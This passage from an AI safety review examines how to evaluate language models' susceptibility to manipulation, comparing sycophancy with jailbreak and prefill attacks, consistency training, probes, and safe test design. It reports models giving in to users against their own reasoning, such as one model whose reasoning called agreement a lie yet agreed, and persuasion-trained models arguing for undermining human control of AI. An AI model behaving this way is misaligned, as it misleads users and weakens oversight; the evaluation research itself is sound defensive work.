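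### Ranking persuaders and measuring susceptibility

These studies rank models as persuaders or manipulators. They don't measure how easily anyone is persuaded, and they can't show whether a persuadee that accepts a harmless claim will also accept a dangerous one. In the nine-test comparison, the persuadee was nearly always the same model, so susceptibility could hardly vary.

Dementaviciute and colleagues repeated two of the tests with a Claude model as the target. The persuaders ranked much as before, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.83 between the old and new orders. *Inter-Agent Influence* found less stable rankings, which changed with both the target model and the setting and had no clear leader.

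Persuaders can also rank in the same order against two persuadees but succeed far more often against one of them. *A Thousand Faces* (2026) used DeepSeek to write persuasive messages on three existing benchmarks and a new one whose simulated persuadees have more detailed life experiences. When DeepSeek also played the persuadee, the simplest method succeeded 78% to 99% of the time on the existing benchmarks but only 20% of the time on the new one. When GPT-5 nano played the persuadee, the rates were 65% to 79% and 25%. The benchmarks also differ in their topics and scoring, so the persuadees may not account for the whole gap, but the success rate clearly depends on more than the persuader.

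An evaluator also cannot assume that a persuasive model is hard to persuade. In the essay experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 was the most successful attacker, obtaining the essay in 41% of conversations, but it was also the easiest target to persuade. Qwen3.5-397B ranked second and Grok 4.20 third in both roles. The match may be a coincidence, since two rankings of three models would agree by chance one time in six.

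## Evidence from training and from inside the models

If training a model to keep its correct arithmetic answers when users dispute them also made it harder to persuade into giving dangerous help, that would be good evidence that the two weaknesses share a cause, because the training targeted only one of them. But a model that had simply learned to reject whatever the user proposes would also pass both tests, so that explanation would have to be ruled out.

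### Training a model to ignore pressure

Consistency training treats sycophancy and jailbreaks as the same problem. The method in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* starts with a clean prompt that the model already handles well, such as an ordinary question or a harmful request that it refuses. A second version adds pressure, such as the user's preference for a wrong answer or a role-play that disguises the harmful request. Training then pushes the model to respond to the second version as it did to the first.

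One form of the method, output training, fine-tunes the model on its own answers to the clean prompts. The other, activation training, works on the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it reads. It minimizes

loss = average of ‖h_pressured(t, l) − h_clean(t, l)‖²,

where h(t, l) is the list of activations at position t in the text and layer l. The average covers every layer and the closing stretch of text that the two prompts share. Neither form teaches the model new facts or new rules about what to refuse. In the toy model of pliability and barriers, both are attempts to lower pliability.

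The table gives each rate before training, after output training and after activation training. The jailbreak rates come from ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously harmful requests.

| Model | Chose the user's wrong answer | Jailbreak succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 51.1%, 38.3%, 36.0% | 54.4%, 2.1%, 16.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 29.6%, 20.0%, 17.6% | 71.3%, 3.5%, 13.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 37.9%, 26.0%, 26.7% | 88.8%, 33.7%, 72.4% |
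| Gemma 3 27B | 32.2%, 20.5%, 19.9% | 76.4%, 11.0%, 56.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.0%, 10.8%, 13.3% | 67.8%, 2.9%, 52.2% |

The researchers trained one set of models against sycophancy and another against jailbreaks, and didn't test either set on the other problem. The results therefore show that the same method can reduce each weakness, which could be true even if the two had nothing in common.

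Results from the two forms of training hint that sycophancy and susceptibility to jailbreaks have different causes. On Gemma 3 4B, activation training and output training reduced sycophancy equally well, to within a point, but jailbreaks succeeded about twice as often after activation training. If both worked by removing one shared weakness, we would expect them to match on jailbreaks too. But part of the gap may come from the method, because activation training compares only the closing text that the prompts share, which limits it against jailbreaks that add text at the end.

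The rates before training show no sign of a shared weakness either. Across the five models, the rank correlation between sycophancy and jailbreak rates is 0. Gemma 2 2B was the worst on sycophancy and the best on jailbreaks, while the other four models ranked in the same order on both. With only five models, this one exception was enough to bring the correlation down to 0.

Some of the improvement on jailbreaks came from refusing more requests overall. After output training, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 73.1% of a set of harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks, down from 98.1%.

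In a newer version, the model writes its own answer to the pressured prompt, and a frozen copy that sees only the clean prompt scores that answer piece by piece. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) report in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* that this cut the average rate of adopting the user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1% across three models. The success rate of a fixed set of jailbreaks fell from between 32% and 38% to at most 1%. They too trained separately for each problem. Both experiments included Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, so they could have tested each trained version of these models on the other problem without further training.

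Their results also show why a low attack success rate after training should be checked against the model's general capability. Older-style output training against jailbreaks left gpt-oss-20b with single-digit accuracy on all three of their capability benchmarks. A model this damaged may fail to give dangerous help only because it fails at most tasks.

### Training on one problem and testing on another

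In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of one model, Gemma 3 27B, against sycophancy, jailbreaks and frustration, meaning the distressed replies that some models give when a user keeps rejecting their answers. They then tested each copy on all three problems and on prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's answer.

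| Trained against | Sycophancy (untrained = 1) | Jailbreak success | Frustration (0 to 10) | Compliance added by prefill attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 | 52 points |
| Sycophancy | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 | 34 points |
| Jailbreaks | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 | 34 points |
| Frustration | 0.94 | 87% | 0.54 | 40 points |

Training against sycophancy removed nearly all of it but left jailbreak success almost unchanged, with a drop from 49% to 47%. The researchers would have needed roughly 5,000 independent attempts on each copy of the model to show that this drop wasn't chance.

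The toy model shows how far this is from what a shared weakness predicts. Suppose the user's suggestion swayed the untrained model on 30% of questions. Cutting that to 4% of its former level leaves 1.2%, which requires pliability to fall by

ln(0.3/0.7) − ln(0.012/0.988) = 3.6.

The same fall in pliability would have cut jailbreak success from 49% to about 3%, and assuming a starting rate of 10% or 60% instead of 30% changes that prediction by about one percentage point. The measured jailbreak rate was 47%, so the training probably made the model more resistant to sycophancy specifically and did little to its general pliability.

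The better score on prefill attacks is harder to interpret. Gautam and colleagues treat it as a benefit that carried over from the sycophancy training, but the score is the compliance rate with the attack minus the rate without it, so it can improve because the model has become more willing to answer harmful requests made without an attack. If compliance stayed at 90% with the attack but rose from 38% to 56% without it, the score would improve from 52 points to 34 even though the model complied with more harmful requests. The copy trained against frustration also scored better on prefill attacks than the untrained model, even though jailbreaks succeeded against it far more often.

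The most worrying of the three copies was trained to stay calm when a user keeps rejecting its answers, which is a harmless form of pressure. This training raised jailbreak success from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request. Its sycophancy score barely changed, so a developer who used sycophancy as the safety check would have missed the problem.

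Training a model against jailbreaks more than halved its sycophancy, which is the best sign in these results that sycophancy and susceptibility to jailbreaks share a cause. But the trained model resisted jailbreaks no better than the original, so the drop in sycophancy didn't come from a measurable gain in jailbreak resistance. Output training against jailbreaks had worked well on the same model in the 2025 experiments, cutting the jailbreak success rate on ClearHarm from 76.4% to 11.0%. The newer experiment used different data and lighter fine-tuning, and either could explain why it didn't improve resistance.

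The training method also differed between copies. The copy trained against sycophancy learned to match its internal activations, while the other two learned to match outputs. In a smaller Gemma model, Gautam and colleagues found that these two methods change the activations in different directions. Training against sycophancy might therefore affect susceptibility to jailbreaks more if the copy learned to match outputs instead, but results from a single model can't show whether it would.

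### Training on exam and safety questions together

The training experiment in DuET-PD produced the largest improvements on both kinds of target. Tan and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one of two possible responses. They applied it to Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest flip rate of their nine models on both exam and safety questions.

One version of the training rewarded the model only for resisting misleading arguments, while a balanced version also rewarded it for accepting valid corrections. The researchers compared both with an instruction to be cautious and critical, which needs no training. The table gives the share of correct answers that the model abandoned under misleading pressure and the share of wrong answers that it changed when the user was right.

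| Version | Abandoned correct answer (exam, safety) | Accepted valid correction (exam, safety) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.65%, 94.16% | 98.74%, 71.65% |
| Cautious instruction | 94.77%, 81.05% | 98.60%, 87.34% |
| Resistance only | 6.57%, 0.67% | 14.35%, 1.22% |
| Balanced | 73.54%, 13.98% | 89.44%, 70.33% |

The training data included both exam and safety questions, so the falls in the two columns don't clearly show that resistance carries over from one to the other. The test questions were new, but they used the same format and persuasion techniques as the training questions. Training on the exam questions alone and then testing on the safety questions would be a much better experiment.

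The resistance-only version did so well mainly because it stopped changing its answers. It accepted about one in seven valid corrections on exam questions and almost none on safety questions. A model can therefore have a flip rate close to zero because it rarely changes its answers for any reason, and an evaluator can distinguish this from resistance to manipulation only by also giving the model valid corrections.

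Balanced training cut the flip rate by 80 percentage points on safety questions but only 23 on exam questions. This is probably because the model had to tell good corrections from bad ones, which was harder on exam questions. It answered only about 37% of those correctly to begin with, so it often couldn't tell whether a correction was right. On safety questions, it could go by whether the proposed answer was safe. Training also raised the share of safety questions that it answered safely before any pressure, from 72% to 89%. A developer who checked only the exam questions would have badly underestimated the improvement on safety.

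### Training a model to persuade

In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on harmless persuasion makes a model more willing to persuade people of harmful things. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 1,000 arguments for 56 claims on non-malicious topics, leaving out arguments written to deceive. They then gave it the topics from Kowal and colleagues' Attempt to Persuade Eval without telling it to persuade anyone. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on malicious replies.

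| Topic | Tried to persuade, original | After harmless persuasion | After malicious replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% | 70% |
| Undermining human control of AI | 25% | 33% | 59% |
| Acts almost everyone considers harmful | 0% | 4% | 82% |

Training on harmless persuasion made the model much more likely to argue for conspiracy theories but had little effect on the gravest topics. The share of those it argued for rose from 0% to 4%, or four topics out of 100, which isn't statistically significant (p ≈ 0.12). The model argued regularly for grave harm only after training on malicious examples. We would expect this pattern if harmless practice makes a model more likely to attempt persuasion in general, while a separate barrier still restrains it on the worst topics.

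Chang and colleagues used one small model and one set of persuasive arguments, and they measured willingness to persuade, not susceptibility. Even so, their result is a reason for developers to watch for harmful side effects from harmless training.

### Whether a model that gives way has changed its mind

Training can show whether two weaknesses change together or separately, but it doesn't explain what happens when a model gives in. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives a rough view of that process. Tang and colleagues had another model check whether the reasoning still contained the correct position when the model gave in, or collapsed. The table gives the share of analysed collapses in which it did.

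| Model | False assumptions | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50% of 52 | 65% of 17 |
| Olmo, reasoning version | 65% of 88 | 89% of 62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% of 95 | 87% of 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 83% of 92 | 84% of 55 |

In one conversation, a user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek's reasoning described agreeing with the user as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but DeepSeek agreed in its reply and left the correction out.

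Across the four models combined, the correct position was still present in 73% of collapses on false assumptions and 85% of collapses on stereotypes. Some of the other collapses came from ignorance, since Olmo had never given the correct position on 37 of the false assumptions. Most collapses therefore look more like going along with the user than a change of belief, especially on stereotypes, the more harmful target.

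This makes the false sum a somewhat better proxy than it first appears, because the test then mostly measures compliance, which is also what a dangerous request tests. But the evidence is indirect, because reasoning traces don't necessarily reveal what caused an answer. A trace may contain the correct position only because the model is recounting what it wrote earlier in the conversation.

Cai seems to have found the reverse, but Cai's figures probably overstate how often the model's belief changed. Most of the successful attacks ended with the model stating the falsehood as fact, and Cai's judge, which worked from the model's replies, counted an unqualified statement as belief. Tang and colleagues also required an unqualified statement before they counted a collapse, yet the reasoning behind most of those statements still contained the correct position.

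The mix also depended slightly on the attack. The simplest attack produced the most apparent belief (84.7% of its successes) and the most elaborate one the least (78.6%). Cai's explanation is that elaborate attacks make the model more cautious, so it gives the requested answer but marks it as hypothetical. If so, two tests with the same success rate may involve different amounts of compliance, and evaluators trying to predict dangerous help should record apparent belief and compliance separately.

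### Two kinds of sycophancy inside a model

If susceptibility to harmless manipulation and susceptibility to dangerous manipulation have one source, we might find it in the model's activations. Researchers mainly look for it with probes and steering vectors. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether the model is giving in to manipulation. A steering vector is the model's average activation when it gives in minus its average activation when it doesn't. Adding the vector to the activations while the model runs should make it give in more often, and subtracting the vector should have the opposite effect.

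In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) used probes and steering vectors to compare factual sycophancy, such as accepting a false claim, with opinion sycophancy, where a model drops a neutral position and endorses the user's view. They trained a probe on each kind and tested each probe on both kinds. A score of 1 means the probe separates the two kinds of reply perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column gives the cosine similarity of the two steering vectors a and b, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

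| Model | Factual probe (on factual, on opinion) | Opinion probe (on opinion, on factual) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.98, 0.91 | 0.93, 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91, 0.61 | 0.92, 0.70 | −0.11 |

In Gemma, opinion sycophancy and factual sycophancy look nearly identical, and the vector for either one worked about equally well on both. In Llama, they are mostly separate. The opinion vector could shift opinion sycophancy by 59 percentage points, while the factual vector shifted it by only 19. Using the two vectors separately reduced Llama's opinion sycophancy to 7%, compared with 14% for a single combined vector.

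Results on the same harmless test might therefore predict results on another harmless test well in one model and poorly in another. Baez and colleagues controlled for topic, length and the wording of the pushback, but they acknowledge that other differences between the two sets of conversations could have affected the results. They also didn't include dangerous requests.

Other researchers disagree about how cleanly sycophancy can be isolated. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports separate directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and flattery, each of which can be strengthened or weakened with little effect on the others. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a direction meant to capture sycophancy captured agreement in general. With neutrally worded questions, where sycophancy was already rare, steering against that direction reduced agreement with correct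 claims by 30%. A model steered this way might look more resistant to false sums only because it disagrees more often.

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found no usable direction for giving in in either of its models. It also warns that a probe can easily fit chance patterns in the small sets of examples researchers typically use, and that earlier studies, including Baez and colleagues', don't report a control for this.

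### Refusal and the recognition of harm

Refusal seems to have its own direction. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* cites work by Arditi and colleagues, who identified a direction for refusal and confirmed its causal role by removing it. A model could therefore stop refusing without becoming more sycophantic, although that depends on how much the directions for refusal and sycophancy overlap.

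Recognizing harm may also be different from refusing. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on 20 base models, which developers had not yet trained to act as assistants. In one task, the probes had to identify whether a request hidden inside a jailbreak was harmful. Each harmful example was paired with a harmless one that had the same jailbreak around the request and the same refusal at the end, so the probes could not use either to tell the two apart. The probes made fewer errors on larger models.

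Information about harm therefore seems to be available inside a model before most of its safety training, even when a jailbreak surrounds the request, but the model may not use it. Jailbreaks may sometimes work by keeping a model from refusing requests it recognizes as harmful. Similarly, models in SPINE often agreed with a falsehood even though their reasoning contained the truth.

Wu and Wei also trained a probe for sycophancy, but in their examples the assistant always agrees with the user and the probe only has to tell whether the user's claim is false, so it may be detecting falsehoods rather than sycophancy. They fitted a separate probe for each task, so their results don't show whether a sycophancy probe would work on harmful requests.

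### Which of the three answers fits

These findings do not fit well with a single general tendency to give way. Llama represents accepting a false claim and endorsing an opinion almost separately, even though these behaviours are very similar, and much closer to each other than accepting a false sum is to complying with a weapon request. The strong overlap in Gemma suggests that some models may still have a general tendency across harmless targets.

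The results fit better with the idea that harmless and dangerous manipulation put the same pressure on a model, but a separate safety barrier also guards against dangerous requests. This allows some effects of training to carry over, is compatible with a distinct refusal direction, and explains why practice in harmless persuasion had so little effect on the most serious topics. Completely separate weaknesses would explain why training against sycophancy did not change susceptibility to jailbreaks, but not why training against jailbreaks more than halved sycophancy.

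Steering can test more directly which of these answers is right. Chang and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B along a sycophancy direction and found that it still never argued for the most serious acts, which suggests that sycophancy alone doesn't weaken the barrier. But they measured unprompted persuasion, and the untrained model had never argued for those acts either, so their test would have missed a small weakening. A stronger test would steer the model the same way while users ask for dangerous help, using requests that it refuses about half the time without steering so that a change in either direction is visible.

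## How to design a safe evaluation

Before choosing a target, an evaluator should write down which decision the test will inform and which result would change it, because harmless targets are enough for some decisions but not others. NAAIMES (2026), best-practice guidance on automated evaluations from an international network of government AI bodies, also starts with objectives and the choice of tests, then covers how to run them.

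| Decision | What a harmless test can contribute | What the evaluator still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Which attacks to study further | A cheap first ranking | A few trials of the leading attacks on dangerous items |
| Whether an update has weakened a model | An early warning | Results for both versions on dangerous items |
| Whether to release a model | A list of the kinds of pressure that work on it | Enough dangerous attempts to put a limit on the failure rate |

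An evaluator who doesn't set a threshold before the test usually notices when the results arrive. If the model gives in to manipulation on 20% of sums, for example, nobody can say whether that is acceptable, and the evaluator may be tempted to choose a threshold that the model has already met.

### Matching the proxy to the danger

The proxy should be an action when the danger is an action, such as helping with a weapon, and a false belief when the danger is that a model will accept a false medical claim. The false belief should preferably be about as hard to check as the medical claim. False sums are easy to score and publish, but recent models gave way on only 1.3% of plain facts in the test by Yang and colleagues.

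The target should also be something the model might plausibly do in that setting. On NTBench, models that almost never followed an irrelevant instruction were more likely to make harmful changes that fitted the task.

The hardest thing to reproduce in a harmless test is a model's safety training against dangerous requests. An evaluator can tell a model to keep a dummy password secret and then see whether an attacker obtains it. This test is harmless and easy to score, but the rule comes from a single instruction, whereas developers train models extensively to refuse requests about weapons. Asking for an insult is a closer match, because models often refuse to insult people without being instructed to refuse. However, GPT-4o mini insulted the user less readily than it explained how to make lidocaine, so a model's resistance to a harmless request can be stronger than its resistance to a dangerous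 one. It makes sense to try both proxies and keep the one that better predicts how models respond to dangerous requests.

A small pilot will expose many bad proxies. If nearly all models resist the manipulation, or nearly all give in, the test can't distinguish between them. If models fail mainly on problems they can't solve, the test is measuring their ability rather than their susceptibility to manipulation.

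### A ladder of targets

An evaluator can use a series of gradually more serious targets rather than a single proxy, keeping the attackers, number of turns and scoring the same throughout.

| Step | Belief | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Silly | A false sum | Printing a marker word |
| Trivial but plausible | The wrong release year for an album | Changing a workshop's starting time |
| Against a mild rule | A stereotype about an invented group | Insulting the user |
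| Moderately serious | A false claim about an invented medicine | Paying the wrong supplier from a test account |
| Dangerous, with restricted access | A false claim that could lead a patient to refuse treatment | Help with a serious crime |

The ladder can show where resistance begins. If a model gives in 60% of the time on the first two steps and 5% on the third, it probably resists breaking even mild rules. If the rate stays at 60% through the fourth step, the evaluator should test the dangerous items soon, because the model has not yet become harder to manipulate.

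Skipping the dangerous items and estimating their results from the trend in milder ones would have failed in the essay experiments by Nogueira and colleagues. Newer models resisted more as the topics became more serious, but the older Qwen2.5-7B's resistance hardly increased.

A ladder also takes more work than a single test, and its steps may differ in difficulty as well as harm. Experts should therefore rate the harm of each target before anyone sees the results. If manipulation succeeds more often on a target the experts rated as more harmful, something other than harm is affecting the rates, as with the medical questions Huang and colleagues used.

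### Whether to include dangerous items

Dangerous items produce hazardous records, but there are other good reasons to leave them out. Leaked items can end up in a model's training data, and a good score may then mean only that the model has seen the test. A university group may have nowhere secure to keep dangerous items. If the whole test is harmless, its designers can publish everything and let other researchers look for mistakes.

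Without any dangerous items, nobody can check whether harmless tests predict susceptibility to dangerous manipulation. The results of the harmless tests may agree with one another and still fail to predict it.

The case for including a small restricted set of dangerous requests is much stronger when the evaluation informs a release decision. Some people will make such requests once the model is public, so leaving them out of the evaluation only delays the discovery of a weakness. A research group comparing attacks can more easily omit them, provided it limits its conclusions to harmless targets.

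Specialists might write a set of a few dozen items for each hazard, which only a few people can access. The evaluator can run the items on an isolated system and delete the replies after scoring. Cutting off each reply once the model has clearly begun to comply reduces the hazard further, but the test then measures only willingness, so an expert still needs to read some complete replies.

Outsiders can still scrutinize an evaluation when access to its test items is restricted. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. It lets them show that their results are reproducible by securely giving test data to the EU's AI Office, and it requires outside evaluators to have information security procedures.

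To calibrate the proxy, the evaluator runs it and the restricted set on at least ten models from several developers. The evaluator then leaves out one developer's models at a time and uses the rest to predict their results on the restricted set. If the predictions are no better than guessing the average, the proxy has failed. Even a useful proxy can give a very inaccurate prediction for one model, as the exam questions did for Gemma-2-9B.

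### What a pass and a fail mean

In this invented example, an evaluator has tested 40 earlier models on both the proxy and the dangerous items and set a pass mark for each.

| | Failed on dangerous items | Passed on dangerous items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed on the proxy | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Passed on the proxy | 2 | 21 | 23 |
| Total | 10 | 30 | 40 |

Before any test, a similar new model has an estimated 25% chance of failing on the dangerous items. The estimate rises to 47% (8/17) if the model fails on the proxy and falls to 9% (2/23) if it passes. Both results are informative, but 9 of the 17 models that failed on the proxy handled the dangerous items well, and 2 of the 23 that passed did not.

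The 9% is also uncertain because it comes from only 23 models. Its 95% interval runs from about 1% to 28%, so the evaluator can't be sure that a pass lowers the risk. None of these figures apply to a model whose developer trained it on the proxy.

A pass means the model resisted this kind of pressure on this kind of target. It may have passed because the attack was weak, it had seen the items before, or it never changes its answers. Including valid corrections and ordinary requests in the test will reveal a model that refuses everything. A pass can justify testing another model first, but not releasing this one without testing its susceptibility to dangerous manipulation.

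A fail means that the pressure can change what the model says or does, but the model may have given way because so little was at stake. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 followed instructions to state falsehoods it judged to be low-harm more often than recent Claude models did. It also gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than they did. But in longer conversations it did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5, and it was Anthropic's most robust model yet on an outside test of prompt injection. An evaluator who saw only the results for low-harm falsehoods might have expected the model to be worse at resisting every kind of attack.

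Failing the proxy test is therefore a good reason to run the matching dangerous test sooner, but it isn't evidence of how often the manipulation in that test will succeed.

### How many attempts a claim needs

Suppose a dangerous attack never succeeds in n independent attempts. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

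upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

With 90 attempts, the bound is about 3.3%. A perfect record over 90 attempts is thus compatible with a model that gives dangerous help about once in 30 attempts. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, the evaluator needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995,

or about 3,000 attempts without a success. If one attempt succeeds, the same bound requires about 4,740.

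Even a 0.1% success rate may be too high for the most serious hazards. At that rate, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The bound also applies only to the attacks tested, and a new attack may work much better.

A small restricted set makes the problem harder. With 60 items, an evaluator could try each one 50 times, for 3,000 attempts in total. If none succeeds, the average success rate on those 60 items is probably below 0.1%. But if the items are a random sample of a hazard, the same 50 attempts per item could still break as many as 4.9% of the hazard's other items. The evaluator would learn more from adding items than from repeating attempts, but a larger restricted set is more dangerous to keep.

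Each hazard category needs enough attempts of its own. If an evaluator spreads 3,000 failed attempts evenly over ten hazards, the upper bound on the success rate for each is about 1%. To be 95% confident in all ten bounds at once, the evaluator would have to raise each to about 1.8%. An overall average can also hide a serious weakness. If a model gives way 2% of the time on each of nine hazards and 40% on the tenth, the average over equal numbers of attempts is only 5.8%.

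Ranking models on a harmless test usually takes far fewer attempts. With V as the variance between models and W as the variance within a model, as before, a reliability of 0.90 requires

n = 9W/V.

To estimate V and W, Dementaviciute and colleagues first ran each persuasion test on five models with 20 items. They then multiplied n by 1.5 where they could, because five models give only a rough estimate of V. In the toy model with equal barriers, the formula gives about 36 attempts per model for false sums and 1,250 for dangerous requests.

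### Recording refusals on both sides

For each conversation, the evaluator should record whether the attacking model really tried to obtain the target and, if so, how the model under attack responded. Here is an invented record of 1,000 conversations.

| Outcome | Conversations |
|---|---|
| The attacker refused openly | 250 |
| The attacker replied but didn't argue for the target | 100 |
| A reply was empty, cut off or unreadable | 50 |
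| The attacker tried, and the target model refused openly | 510 |
| The attacker tried, and the target model avoided the request | 72 |
| The attacker tried and obtained the target | 18 |

The attack succeeded in 18 of 1,000 conversations (1.8%), or 18 of the 600 in which the attacker actually tried (3%). The evaluator should report both rates, because only the second excludes conversations in which the attacker refused. Five of the seven academic studies that Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted didn't mention refusals.

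If the attacker refuses mainly on the gravest items, dropping its refusals can introduce a different error, because the remaining attempts come mostly from milder items. It is better to use an attacker that doesn't refuse, such as a helpful-only model, which has little or no training to refuse harmful requests. People can also write the messages in advance, although these can't adapt to the target model's replies.

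Refusals by the attacker matter especially when the attack never succeeds. If the attacker tried in only 30 of 90 conversations, the upper bound on the success rate is 9.5%, not 3.3%. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* addresses a similar problem by committing developers to give test teams enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

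### Auditing the script

A difference between harmless and dangerous results may come from the wording or layout of the test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in SycEval, a test of sycophancy. SycEval reports that models give way more often when the user objects before the model answers than when the user objects afterwards. But at the two weakest of its four levels of pressure, only the earlier objection named an answer for the model to adopt.

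Gupta and colleagues tested the missing version, in which the later objection also named an answer, in five set-ups with three small open models. Naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched the user's claim by 14 to 49 percentage points, depending on the set-up. When both objections named an answer, models gave way to the earlier one less often than to the later one in three of the five set-ups, the opposite of SycEval's result.

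The separate figures for questions the model first answered correctly and those it first answered incorrectly are even more revealing. In the table, the user is wrong when the model's first answer was correct and right when it was incorrect.

| Model | Agreed with a wrong user (no answer named, answer named) | Agreed with a right user (no answer named, answer named) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18.5%, 43.5% | 12.1%, 77.8% |
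| Qwen3-4B | 2.0%, 1.0% | 13.8%, 42.4% |

For Qwen3-4B, the whole increase came from accepting correct answers. An evaluator who combined the two columns would have mistaken this improvement for greater susceptibility.

The audit suggests a serious problem with comparing a model's acceptance of false sums to its compliance with weapon requests. In a false-sum test, the user usually supplies the answer and the model only has to repeat it, whereas a request for dangerous help requires the model to produce the content itself. An evaluator can reduce this difference by using a harmless task that also requires the model to write original content, such as a short essay defending a false claim.

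Even the position of an instruction can affect how often a model gives way to a user's objection. Gupta and colleagues moved an instruction to answer with a single letter out of the objection and into the original question. On the same 36 questions, Qwen2.5-3B then gave way 19.0 percentage points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often. The wording also changed slightly. The effect on Qwen3-4B wasn't statistically significant, but the difference between the two models was.

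To audit a script, the evaluator should compare the harmless and dangerous versions line by line and list every difference except the target. For each difference that could matter, the evaluator should add a version that changes only that feature. The evaluator should also check any length limits. When Dementaviciute and colleagues removed a limit on the length of debate messages, the test's reliability rose from 0.74 to 0.93 and its ranking of the models changed greatly.

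### Auditing the scorer

Gupta and colleagues also had four people label 48 replies without seeing the automated judge's verdicts. They measured agreement with kappa, which removes the agreement we would expect by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The judge agreed with the majority of the four people about as well as the people agreed with each other. Its kappa against the majority was 0.70, while pairs of people averaged 0.63. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

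This check works well when giving way is common, but 48 random replies would be nearly useless for testing whether the judge catches rare dangerous successes. If 1% of replies were dangerous, a sample of 48 would contain none 62% of the time, and in those cases a judge that labelled every reply safe would agree perfectly with people.

When successes are rare, people should read every reply the judge flags and a random sample of the rest. The evaluator should also add replies that experts already know to be dangerous and count how many the judge flags. If it flags only two thirds of them, as in Timm and colleagues' human check of biology responses, 3,000 attempts with no flagged success give an upper bound of 0.15% on the success rate. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 4,500 attempts.

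False alarms can distort the result even more. Suppose the true success rate is 0.1% and the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies. Among 3,000 replies, it would flag about 30 safe ones and at most three dangerous ones, so the reported rate would be roughly ten times the true rate.

### Safeguards in experiments with people

When the targets are people, the evaluator must also plan for the possibility that the manipulation succeeds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* distinguishes the harm of being manipulated from the harm caused by the resulting choice. Google DeepMind's researchers greatly reduced the harm from choices by using fictional funds and supplements, but participants still experienced the manipulation. A research ethics committee chaired by independent academics oversaw the work.

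Consent is difficult because participants who know exactly how a model will try to manipulate them may be unusually careful, which would make the danger look smaller than it is. Telling them nothing gives a more realistic result but takes away their chance to refuse. A reasonable compromise is to tell them beforehand that some information may be misleading and that they can leave at any time without losing their pay, then explain the details afterwards. This is acceptable only if the outcome is easy to reverse.

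The evaluator should also exclude people who are facing a similar decision in real life, such as whether to begin a treatment. This makes the experiment safer but less realistic. Participants in the DeepMind study's health experiment chose the topic most relevant to them from sleep, digestion and inflammation. This kept them interested, but it also meant the conversation might concern a real health problem.

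DeepMind debriefed its participants with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. This can show participants that a supplement doesn't exist, but it is harder to undo a change of opinion about a real policy, such as one of the study's topics, replacing India's farm subsidies with cash payments. An evaluator should therefore measure the belief again after the debriefing and a few weeks later, and compare it with the beliefs of people who weren't manipulated. If a clear difference remains, the effect was less reversible than the evaluator assumed.

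Financial losses are easier to reverse. If participants give up part of a bonus for an imaginary product, the evaluator can repay them afterwards.

Stopping rules should cover individual conversations and the whole study. A conversation should end if the participant becomes distressed, mentions a crisis, or plans to act on the advice outside the study. The study should pause after any serious harm, or if follow-up shows that false beliefs persist in more than an agreed share of participants. Following up with a small first group before recruiting the rest limits the number of people affected. The evaluator should also compare how many people leave each condition early, because the people most upset by the manipulation may be missing from the final results.

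### Current practice in the laboratories

Google DeepMind and Anthropic reduce the danger in different ways. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the capabilities it monitors for severe risk. Its experiments with people use nearly harmless choices, but King notes that the company tests dangerous topics such as terrorism and child safety separately.

Anthropic's test keeps the goal dangerous but makes the setting artificial. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, an online summary of an earlier version of the test, describes a model trying to run a voter suppression campaign on simulated social media, where moderators and opponents get in its way. No real voter sees the messages. A harmful goal tests a model's willingness and planning better than a harmless one would, although simulated people may be easier or harder to persuade than real ones.

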